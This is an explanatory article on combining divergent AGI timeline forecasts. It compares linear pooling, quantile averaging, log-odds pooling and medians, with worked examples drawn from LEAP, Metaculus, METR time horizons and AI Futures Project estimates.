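# Combining disagreeing forecasts of AI progress: when averaging reduces error and when it hides two different futures

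## What AI forecasts say and how they can disagree

AI forecasts estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, or how able it will be by a given date. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work. Informed forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Some expect it in 2027 or 2028, others around the middle of the century or later. Survey organisers, forecasting websites and research groups usually publish an aggregate, which combines several forecasts into one. An aggregate is easier to plan with than a hundred separate opinions, and it can be more accurate than most of them because individual errors partly cancel. But averaging early and late dates may produce a date that hardly anyone expects.

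### Three kinds of forecast

The most familiar kind of forecast gives the date of an event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of this kind from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the panel put AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

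Other forecasts estimate a value, such as a benchmark score, on a fixed date. One widely used value is the time horizon measured by the research nonprofit METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. An AI with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. When the LEAP survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed. Forecasts of values can be graded soon after they are made. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) grades 18 months of them.

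A forecaster can also give the probability that an event will happen by a certain date. On average, LEAP's experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to that of the rise of humans.

A forecast distribution spreads probability over all possible dates, and it can be summarised by either a probability or a date. Adding up the probability from the earliest date onwards gives a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the event has happened by each year. The curve's value at 2040 is the probability that the event has happened by then, and the date at which the curve reaches 50% is the median. The mode is the single most likely year, where the distribution peaks.

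A forecast's median and mode can differ by years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, head of a modelling group called the AI Futures Project, held earlier in 2026 for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, its median was 2030, and its middle 80% ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of such AI arriving by 2028, because so much of the probability lay in a long right tail. The gap between mode and median also caused trouble for his best-known publication, the scenario *AI 2027*. Many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction, but one of its authors explained, in the online discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, that its timing was close to the mode for most of its authors.

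Turning a value into a date requires judgment. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, used METR's time horizon to date the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. They had to estimate how fast the horizon doubles (every four months, according to Kokotajlo) and how long a horizon an automated coder must have. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one, which moves the date about half a year earlier if the doubling time stays at four months. By August the same three researchers called the method's weaknesses "huge". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted that an automated coder must correspond to any finite horizon, and noted that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will steepen,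 which can lead to vastly different predictions.

The horizon also depends on the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on programming tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources than on METR's own set, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work.

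### How far apart the dates are

Most of the forecasts that end up in aggregates come from five kinds of sources. Surveys ask many researchers the same questions; the largest, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, had thousands of respondents. Standing panels such as LEAP question the same people repeatedly. Forecasting platforms let anyone enter a forecast and revise it later. Metaculus, the best known, has an AGI question with nearly 2,000 responses. Research groups such as the AI Futures Project build quantitative models and then adjust the output using their judgment. Individuals, especially the heads of AI companies, simply state their views.

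80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews several groups of forecasters and finds a different weakness in each. Company leaders see the next systems first but have a motive to hype them. Researchers know the technology but may not be good at forecasting. Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

Three more sources give recent figures from company leaders and modellers. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports a new estimate that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave in October 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), tied a forecast to scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI improves with computing power. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the AI Futures Project's dates in November.

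| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines better than humans at every task | 50% by 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
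| Metaculus, February 2026 | AI that meets four conditions, including robotic skills | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| Amodei, June 2026 | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Likely if scaling laws hold for a year or two more | Amodei |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full cognitive range of the human brain | Within two to three years | Mint |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |

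The LEAP dates in the table assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives only an 80% chance. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the unconditional chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying the medians of separate questions. Superforecasters on the panel also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a slightly earlier conditional date, 2047.

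According to 80,000 Hours, the median Metaculus forecast in 2020 put the first general AI system 50 years away. That estimate then fell steeply, before rising by two years in the year to February 2026. A spring 2026 copy of the listing on Longterm Wiki gives a median of August 2032. The pooled forecast is also wide, and in a 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), its middle half ran from November 2027 to December 2041.

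Some of the difference between rows arises because the forecasts were made at different times. Hassabis was still saying five to ten years in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions. At the turn of the year, its model put autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, a delay reported in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Then, on November 5, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI itself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The AI Futures Project still shortened its timelines within a week. The LEAP and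 Metaculus figures in the table predate the METR report, so an aggregate of all six rows would combine forecasts from people who had seen it with forecasts from people who could not have.

### Different questions, and what remains without them

A larger part of the spread comes from definitions. LEAP's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. LEAP forecasts the year in which most panelists agree that such a system exists, which could be later than the year it first exists. The Metaculus definition is stricter in requiring robotics but laxer in other respects. 80,000 Hours objects that a model could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs or have new scientific ideas.

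Some forecasts are barely defined. The last prediction for the coming year in investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* is just "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026) asks in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* how anyone is supposed to grade it. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was so vague that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first had to construct a version that events could prove false.

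Wording alone can move an answer by decades. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the 69-year gap to deployment, because full automation requires the economy to adopt the machines after they are built. 80,000 Hours objects that occupations are just bundles of tasks and suggests that respondents may not have thought the questions through. Averaging 2047 with 2116 would give a year that answers neither question. Averaging LEAP's 2050 with a modeller's 2027 would likewise give a year, 2038 or 2039, that doesn't correspond to any particular event.

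Agreeing on terms would not settle the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasters still differ substantially when definitions and information are held constant. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The 2023 survey is consistent with this finding, since researchers who answered the same question about machines and tasks gave dates from the next few years to hundreds of years away. That range is far wider than the 10 to 15 years by which a change of framing can shift an estimate.

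A milder disagreement followed the METR report. Lifland and colleagues concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would prefer to the best human research team in the world, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz read the same report and used the same term. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance at under 50%, "but not so far under".

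According to RAND, the remaining disagreement is about whether current approaches will scale to AGI or have limits that require a new architecture, how fast capability will grow once AI starts to speed up its own development, and how quickly AI will transform the world outside the laboratory. People can disagree on all of these even when they define their terms the same way, and methods for combining forecasts are suited to such disagreements. Forecasts that use different definitions need to be sorted before anyone combines them.

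### Three meanings of "bimodal"

When several people forecast the same well-defined question, within-forecaster uncertainty is the width of each person's own distribution, and between-forecaster disagreement is the distance between their central forecasts. The two can vary independently, and much loose talk of "bimodal" AI forecasts comes from confusing them. A bimodal forecast has two separate peaks with little probability between them, but people use the word in at least three ways.

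Disagreement can mean that forecasters form two camps, one with early central dates and one with late ones, with few people in between. Press coverage encourages this picture. Mother Jones contrasts Kokotajlo and others who fear an intelligence explosion within a year or so with sceptics who find the evidence too thin, although it adds that even the worried community mostly expects the extreme risks to be years off. The table above has no entries between 2033 and 2047, but it cannot show how the people in between are distributed, because its rows are mostly summaries of groups or the views of prominent individuals, on different questions.

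"Bimodal" can also describe a pooled curve, whose shape depends on both the width of the individual forecasts and the distance between them. For example, one forecaster's bell curve might be centred on 2030 and another's, equally wide, on 2050. Averaging their probabilities year by year produces two peaks only if the centres are more than two standard deviations apart (the standard deviation measures a bell curve's width). If each forecaster's standard deviation is five years, the average has a deep dip around 2040. If it is twelve years, the average has a single broad peak at 2040, even though the two centres are still 20 years apart.

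Real forecasts of AI tend to be wide. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each gave a distribution for the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but Ord's Forethought essay shows that all three distributions have a single peak and a long right-hand tail, and that they overlap a good deal.

Finally, one person's forecast can have two peaks. Amodei's statement that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two could lead to such a forecast. Someone who accepts that statement, gives the scaling laws a 50% chance of holding that long, and thinks a replacement for current methods would take twenty years has one peak around 2028 and another in the late 2040s. If everyone on a panel held this forecast, the pooled curve would have two peaks even though the panel agreed.

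An aggregate forecast may have a gap in the middle because forecasters disagree with each other or because each of them sees two distinct possible outcomes, and a smooth aggregate may hide either situation. Forecasters respond in four main ways. Some take a plain average. Some give more weight to people with better records and push the result away from 50%. Others keep one very broad distribution, and others plan for separate scenarios instead of merging the forecasts. They disagree about what it means when informed people give answers decades apart to the same question: whether the truth is likely to lie somewhere between the answers, or whether the answers describe different futures, only one of which can happen.

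## How the common ways of combining forecasts work

Choosing a formula for combining forecasts means taking a position on whether the truth probably lies between them, though people often don't notice they are doing so. Suppose forecaster A expects AGI in 2030 and forecaster B expects it in 2050. They use the same definition of AGI, and each gives a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of three years. A therefore puts about 95% of the probability between 2024 and 2036, and B puts about 95% between 2044 and 2056. These forecasts are unrealistically narrow, but they make the differences between the formulas clearer. Both forecasters get equal weight throughout.

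### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

The linear pool averages probabilities. For any year x, it is the weighted mean of the forecasters' probabilities that AGI has arrived by then:

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x)

Here F₁ and F₂ are the two cumulative curves, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to one. With equal weights, the pooled curve climbs to nearly 50% around 2030, stays almost flat from 2036 to 2044, then climbs to 100% around 2050. The pooled distribution keeps both peaks, each at half its original height.

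The pool's mean is 2040, a year with almost no probability. By the law of total variance, the pool's variance (the square of its standard deviation) is the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their means. Each forecaster's variance is 3² = 9. Each mean lies ten years from 2040, so the variance of the means is 10² = 100. The pool's variance is therefore 109, with 9 from the forecasters' own uncertainty and 100 from their disagreement. Its standard deviation is about 10.4 years.

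Quantile averaging works on years instead. For any probability u, it takes the year in which each forecaster's cumulative curve reaches u, and averages those years:

Q(u) = w₁Q₁(u) + w₂Q₂(u)

Quantile averaging takes the years in which the two forecasts reach the same probability and averages them. A's curve reaches 10% in early 2026 and B's in early 2046, so the aggregate reaches 10% in early 2036. The medians, 2030 and 2050, average to 2040. Repeating this for every probability produces a single bell curve centered on 2040 with a standard deviation of three years. On a graph of cumulative probability against year, the linear pool averages the two curves vertically, while quantile averaging averages them horizontally.

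The combined curve is bell-shaped because quantile averaging of curves that differ only in location and width gives another curve of the same kind, whose location and width are the averages of the originals (*Forecast combinations*, 2022). *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with forecasts of disease cases. A curve around 100 cases with a standard deviation of 10 and a curve around 120 with a standard deviation of 5 combine into one around 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5. In the AGI example, the combined curve therefore doesn't show the 20-year disagreement. If A had expected AGI in 2039 and B in 2041, quantile averaging would have produced the same curve.

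Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that the two methods always give the same mean and that the quantile average always has the lower variance. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends the result to a wider class of measures of spread, with exceptions that rarely occur in practice. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes an intermediate method that averages the curves along a slanted line, between the vertical and the horizontal, and also gives the same mean.

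Howerton and colleagues connect each method to an assumption about why forecasters differ. The linear pool suits forecasts that describe alternative possible futures, because their disagreement is then information about what may happen. Quantile averaging suits forecasts that are noisy copies of one correct distribution, because their disagreement then resembles sampling error and should cancel. In *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) state the first assumption more exactly. If someone thought that one of the forecasters had the right model, but didn't know which, and gave each a probability equal to their weight, that person's own forecast would be the linear pool.

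Evidence on quantile averaging from other fields is mixed. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, tested it on 49 studies of expert judgment. In 28 of them, a standard test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis that its probabilities were accurate. But *Forecast combinations* cites work in which quantile averaging beat the linear pool when the individual forecasts had large biases. These findings are compatible because quantile averaging can make the centre of the forecast more accurate if the biases partly offset each other, but it keeps the width that the forecasters chose, so if they were overconfident, the aggregate will be too.

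### Why one near-zero forecast can dominate

Many questions concern a single deadline, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2035. A gives this a probability of 95%. B gives it about one chance in 3.5 million, because 2035 is five standard deviations before B's central date. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 48%, the same as the linear pool's curve at 2035. The quantile average gives 5%.

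The geometric mean of odds gives a far lower figure. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so A's odds are about 20 to 1 and B's are 1 to 3.5 million. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives odds of about 1 to 420, a probability of 0.2%. The same calculation with logarithms is a plain average:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂/(1 − p₂))

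On this scale, even odds are zero, A's forecast is +3 and B's is −15, so their average is −6. B dominates because B's forecast is five times as far from even odds as A's, although the two look almost equally extreme as percentages. If B had said one in a thousand, the arithmetic mean would still be 48%, but the geometric mean of odds would be 12%. The geometric mean therefore depends heavily on how small B's probability is, which in this example comes from the thin tails of the normal curve. B may have no evidence to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million.

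Sometimes a near-zero probability does reflect evidence. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a monster under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, finds nothing, and gives it a 0.04% chance, splitting the rest equally between the other two. A second expert does the same with the second bed. Someone who knew both findings would be nearly certain that the monster was under the third bed. The linear pool gives the third bed only 50%. The logarithmic pool, which takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales them to add up to one, gives it 95%. With two outcomes, the logarithmic pool is the same as the geometric mean of odds. Neyman points out that logarithms of odds measure the strength of evidence, so this method averages the experts' evidence. When their evidence is independent, it would be better to add it, which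 is one argument for extremizing.

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so one unreliable forecaster in a large group can't move their mean very far, whereas log odds have no limits, so the same forecaster could move their mean by any amount. The post also argues that extreme probabilities don't always come from strong evidence. For example, one expert might give every possible sequence of 20 coin flips the same chance, about one in a million, while another gives a particular sequence 10%. The first expert's probability is more extreme, but the second is claiming to know something remarkable about the coin.

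Commenters replied with the example of a lottery. If nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten, the arithmetic mean is about one in a hundred, which makes a ticket seem well worth buying. Another commenter gave an example in which the outlier is right. Nine people guess at the chance of catching a virus with a given genetic sequence, while the tenth has looked the sequence up and found it in every variant of the coronavirus. The numbers are the same in both examples, so no formula that uses only the numbers can get both right. One commenter also ran a simulation in which all the experts saw the same evidence accumulate but stopped watching at different, unknown times. Those who stopped later knew more and tended to give more extreme probabilities, and averaging the logarithms of odds did better. This supports using the geometric mean when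 more confident forecasters have more information. In AI forecasting, however, a tiny probability may come from a curve that someone fitted to three answers on a questionnaire, rather than from more information.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that extreme probabilities made the geometric mean of odds hard to use on the 2023 survey of AI researchers. For nearly every year, many respondents' fitted curves gave probabilities indistinguishable from 0 or 1, and a single 0 or 1 forces the geometric mean of odds to the same value. Moving extreme probabilities to some limit makes the calculation possible, but the limit then largely determines the result. With limits of roughly 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds came out close to the arithmetic mean. In effect, the arithmetic mean treats a respondent who says 1% much like one who says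 10%. Adamczewski thinks this discards too much information, since the survey asked some respondents for the dates at which they would give 10% and 90%.

Quantile averaging fails on the same data because forecast dates have no upper limit. Respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000.

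### The median

The median of a group's forecasts is the middle one when they are sorted. A few absurd answers barely change it, and it gives the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities or over years. Adamczewski chose it for the second reason, but expressed very low confidence that it was better than the arithmetic mean. In the 2023 data, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, so it makes the group look more confident.

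The median can change sharply when a group splits into two camps. Suppose 51 people share A's forecast and 49 share B's. The median is then A's forecast, with a 95% chance of AGI by 2035. If two people move from A's camp to B's, the median becomes B's forecast, and the chance by 2035 drops to almost zero. The arithmetic mean moves only from 49% to 47%. A sudden change in a median may therefore mean only that a few people near the middle changed sides. With exactly 50 people in each camp, the median is usually the average of the two middle values. Taken over probabilities, it gives a 48% chance by 2035, but taken over years, it gives a central date of 2040, so the two versions no longer agree when the group is evenly split.

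### Grading the results

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It should give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, and a rule that does this is called proper. One obvious rule, scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, is not proper. In Neyman's example, a weather forecaster believes the chances of sun, cloud and rain are 70%, 20% and 10%. Under this rule, her expected score is 0.54 if she reports those beliefs and 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun.

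For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is usually the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so higher is better and zero is perfect. Both are proper, but they penalize confident errors differently. If AGI arrives by 2035, the arithmetic mean of 48% gets a Brier score of 0.27, and the geometric mean of odds gets almost 1, the worst possible. Their log scores are −0.7 and −6.0. The log score has no worst value because it falls without limit as the probability given to what happened approaches zero. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2035, the geometric mean of odds is nearly perfect on both measures, and the arithmetic mean gets 0.23 and −0.6.

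When a forecast is a whole distribution of dates, the log score uses the probability density (probability per year) at the actual date. The table shows this score for two possible outcomes. The third row comes from taking the geometric mean of the odds for each year's cumulative probability, which produces a peak about half as wide as either forecaster's.

| Method | Resulting forecast | Chance by 2035 | Log score if AGI comes in 2030 | Log score if AGI comes in 2040 |
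|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Peaks at 2030 and 2050 | 48% | −2.7 | −7.6 |
| Quantile averaging | One peak at 2040 | 5% | −7.6 | −2.0 |
| Geometric mean of odds, year by year | One narrow peak at 2040 | 0.2% | −12.2 | −1.2 |
| Median of 51 As and 49 Bs | A's forecast | 95% | −2.0 | −7.6 |

The linear pool scores better than quantile averaging when one forecaster is right. Quantile averaging scores better only when AGI arrives well inside the gap between the forecasts, from about mid-2034 to mid-2045, so that A is too early and B too late. Bracketing, where the true date lies between the two central dates, isn't enough by itself. If AGI arrives in 2033, the forecasts bracket it, but the linear pool still scores better because 2033 is well within A's range. If both forecasters are too early and AGI arrives in 2060, the linear pool scores −8.3 and quantile averaging −24.2.

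These scores also show how likely it must be that one of the two camps is exactly right before the linear pool is the better choice. If the only possible dates are 2030, 2040 and 2050, the linear pool has the better expected log score when that probability is above 53%. Under the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline and so gives credit for near misses, the threshold is 54%.

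According to *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), Neyman and Tim Roughgarden proved that every proper scoring rule has a matching way of combining forecasts, the one that guarantees the largest improvement over trusting an expert picked at random. The linear pool matches the Brier score, and the logarithmic pool matches the log score. An organisation that has decided how much harm a confident error would do has therefore partly settled which formula to use.

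### Combining two trends

Forecasts of values raise another difficulty, because the same forecast can be written on several scales. Suppose one forecaster expects METR's time horizon to double every seven months and another expects it to double every four. Over 24 months, the first implies growth by a factor of 2^(24/7), or about 11, and the second by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. There are at least three natural ways to average them:

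- Averaging the levels, 11 and 64, gives 37-fold growth.
- Averaging their logarithms gives 26-fold growth. This is the same as averaging the number of doublings.
- Averaging the doubling times gives 5.5 months, and hence 21-fold growth.

METR measured an 80% horizon of just over three hours in May 2026. Two years of growth from there would lead to 33 hours on the slow trend and 198 hours on the fast one. The three averages are 116, 81 and 64 hours, a range of about three working weeks down to about a week and a half.

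None of these is the correct average in general. Averaging levels gives the faster forecast most of the weight, and its share grows over time. After five years, the slow trend has grown 380-fold and the fast one almost 33,000-fold, so the slow forecast contributes about 1% of the total. Averaging logarithms treats a forecast of double the true value and a forecast of half the true value as equally wrong, which seems reasonable for something that grows exponentially. Averaging doubling times gives the lowest result because the growth rate is inversely proportional to the doubling time.

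The wording of a survey question can also make this choice without anyone noticing. A survey might ask when the horizon will have grown 64-fold. The fast forecaster answers 24 months and the slow one 42, so the average is 33 months, which corresponds to a doubling time of 5.5 months. A survey could instead ask the same two people, with the same beliefs, for the level on a fixed date. Averaging the logarithms of their answers would put the 64-fold mark at about 31 months, and averaging the levels themselves would put it at about 27.

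Revisions to the doubling time matter for the same reason. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Over two years, these changes triple the growth that Kokotajlo's estimate implies and nearly double the growth that Lifland's implies.

The linear pool partly avoids this problem. It assigns a 50% chance each to growth of about 11-fold and about 64-fold, and changing the scale relabels those outcomes without changing their probabilities. A single number taken from the pool, such as its mean, still depends on the scale. With quantile averaging, the whole combined distribution depends on the scale, because the method averages the forecast values.

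### New evidence and merged outcomes

Statisticians have also compared these methods by whether they give consistent answers. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the early work, much of which tried to derive the right formula from a few reasonable requirements, two of which conflict.

One desirable property of a pooling method is that the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter. If everyone learns the same new fact and agrees on what it implies, updating each forecast and then combining them should give the same result as combining them first and then updating the aggregate. Statisticians call this external Bayesianity. The linear pool lacks this property, as the AGI example shows. Suppose 2035 passes without AGI, and someone wants the chance that it arrives by 2040. Updating the pooled forecast gives 5%, because A had given AGI only a 5% chance of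 arriving after 2035, so the update shifts nearly all the weight to B. But if A and B each update their own forecasts and the organiser then averages them with equal weights, the answer is 50%, because A now expects AGI almost immediately and still has half the weight. The logarithmic pool, applied to the full distributions, gives 47% either way.

The linear pool may not be at fault here. A has just made a bad forecast, and giving A equal weight again ignores that. If the organiser reduces A's weight in line with how poorly A predicted the evidence, both orders give 5%. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that the requirement is unattractive when forecasters start from different beliefs, and proposes a weaker version that the linear pool can meet. The practical problem remains for panels that question their members again after major news but keep the same weights.

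The other requirement is that merging outcomes shouldn't change their total probability. The chance of AGI by 2035 should be the same whether the organiser combines the forecasters' answers to that question or combines their full distributions and adds up the probability before 2035. The linear pool gives 48% both ways. The logarithmic pool gives 5% when applied to the full distributions but 0.2% when applied to the yes-or-no question. In this case, its combined distribution happens to be the same as the one from quantile averaging. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a simpler example, in which exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. One commenter suggested rescaling the results to 100%. The author replied that the probability of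 the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

This kind of consistency can also waste information. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of asking two unfamiliar professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether he is an extraterrestrial. If one of them takes the extraterrestrial possibility seriously, that is a good reason to ignore their views on where he lives. A formula with fixed weights that uses only the probabilities for New Jersey and California can't take that into account.

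Christian Genest proved in 1984 that any formula that meets both requirements, and reproduces the group's view when everyone agrees, must adopt one person's forecast and ignore the rest (cited in Pennock and Wellman, *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, 2013). Koliander and colleagues checked ten methods against twelve proposed requirements, and this "dictatorship" satisfied ten of them, more than any other method. They conclude that meeting many requirements doesn't make a method useful. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Genest and Zidek had a more basic objection, that an aggregate isn't any one person's belief, so there is no reason it should behave like one.

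Even the linear pool can give inconsistent forecasts when people answer different questions. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give an example with three judges who each skip one of three questions. Each judge's answers are consistent, but averaging them gives a 20% chance that two events both happen and a 10% chance for one of those events, which is impossible. Large AI surveys run the same risk because they often ask respondents different questions to keep the questionnaire short.

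## The case for averaging: individual errors cancel

In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton visited a competition to guess the weight of an ox. *Forecast combinations* recounts that the average of the 787 guesses was remarkably close to the true weight, and the middle guess was within nine pounds of it. In 1924 the psychologist Gordon got a similar result from people judging the weights of objects, and psychologists argued about the reason for some twenty years. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reports that the debate ended when the effect turned out to be statistical rather than psychological. The improvement follows from arithmetic, so averaging can help even a group with no special insight.

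### The error of an average

Call the forecasts x₁ to xₙ, their average m and the true value t. Each forecaster's error has two parts, the distance from the forecast to the average and the distance from the average to the truth:

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t)

Now square both sides and average over all the forecasters. The product of the two parts drops out, because distances from an average always add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives an identity:

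(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of the forecasts. Variance can't be negative, so the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the individual forecasts' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever any of them disagree. This holds even if the forecasters are unskilled, biased or not independent.

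For forecasters A and B, at 2030 and 2050, the average is 2040 and the spread is 10² = 100.

| AGI arrives in | A's squared error | B's squared error | Average of the two | Squared error of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 2035 | 25 | 225 | 125 | 25 |
| 2040 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2060 | 900 | 100 | 500 | 400 |

The last two columns always differ by 100. So under squared error, 2040 is a safer bet than picking A or B by coin toss, even if neither forecaster takes 2040 seriously.

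The same identity applies to probabilities, because the Brier score is a squared error. On the question of AGI by 2035, the 48% blend of A's and B's probabilities scores 0.27 if AGI arrives by then and 0.23 if it doesn't. The two forecasters' scores average 0.50 and 0.45 respectively, so the blend's error is lower by about 0.23 either way, which is the variance of the two probabilities.

Part of the gain from averaging here comes from squaring the errors. If we measure errors in years instead, averaging helps only when the two forecasts bracket the outcome, meaning that one is too early and the other too late, so their errors partly cancel. If AGI arrives in 2035, A is off by 5 years and B by 15, an average of 10, while the blend is off by only 5. If AGI arrives in 2060, both forecasts are too early. A is off by 30 years and B by 10, an average of 20, and the blend is also off by 20.

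Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, point out that if two judges' estimates ever fall on opposite sides of the truth, averaging must beat the average judge over the whole set of estimates. This holds for any convex measure of error, meaning one that counts each further year of error at least as heavily as the year before. In their experiments, people often wrongly expected the average of two estimates to be no more accurate than the average judge.

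If two forecasters are each equally likely to be early or late, independently, their forecasts will bracket the truth half the time, with one too early and the other too late. *Forecast combinations* warns that bracketing is rare in practice, because forecasters usually use similar methods and overlapping information.

Averaging can make forecasts score worse when the error measure isn't convex. Suppose a forecast counts as a success only if it falls within two years of the event. If AGI arrives in 2030, A succeeds but B and the blend both fail, so the blend does worse than the forecasters did on average. Anyone who cites the identity to support a blended date is assuming that a near miss deserves some credit.

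### Mean or median

The mean can also be "better than the average forecaster" while being worse than nearly every individual forecaster. On the 2023 survey question with a mean answer of about 784,000 years, the median answer of 70 will almost certainly be closer to the truth than the mean, and so will nearly every other answer. The identity still holds because a few absurd answers make the average squared error enormous.

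The main reason to use a median for dates is that it limits the influence of extreme forecasts. But unlike the mean, its squared error can exceed the forecasters' average squared error. If three forecasters say 2030, 2031 and 2060, and AGI arrives in 2060, the median has a squared error of 841, while the forecasters average 580. The mean, slightly past 2040, has a squared error of about 387. The median does worse here because it limits the influence of an extreme forecast even when that forecast is right.

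The evidence doesn't settle whether the mean or the median is better. Among the studies that *Forecast combinations* reviews, one found no significant difference, one favoured the mean, and two, including Galton's, favoured the median. Another found that trimmed means, which drop the most extreme forecasts before averaging the rest, are attractive when forecasts vary a lot, as forecast AGI dates do.

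### A hundred forecasters can be worth two

The identity describes a set of forecasts after the outcome is known. How much error to expect beforehand depends on whether the forecasters tend to go wrong together. Suppose that each forecaster's errors average out to zero over many questions and have variance s², and that the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. The sum of n errors then has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs², with one term for each forecaster and one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the expected squared error of the average:

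s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

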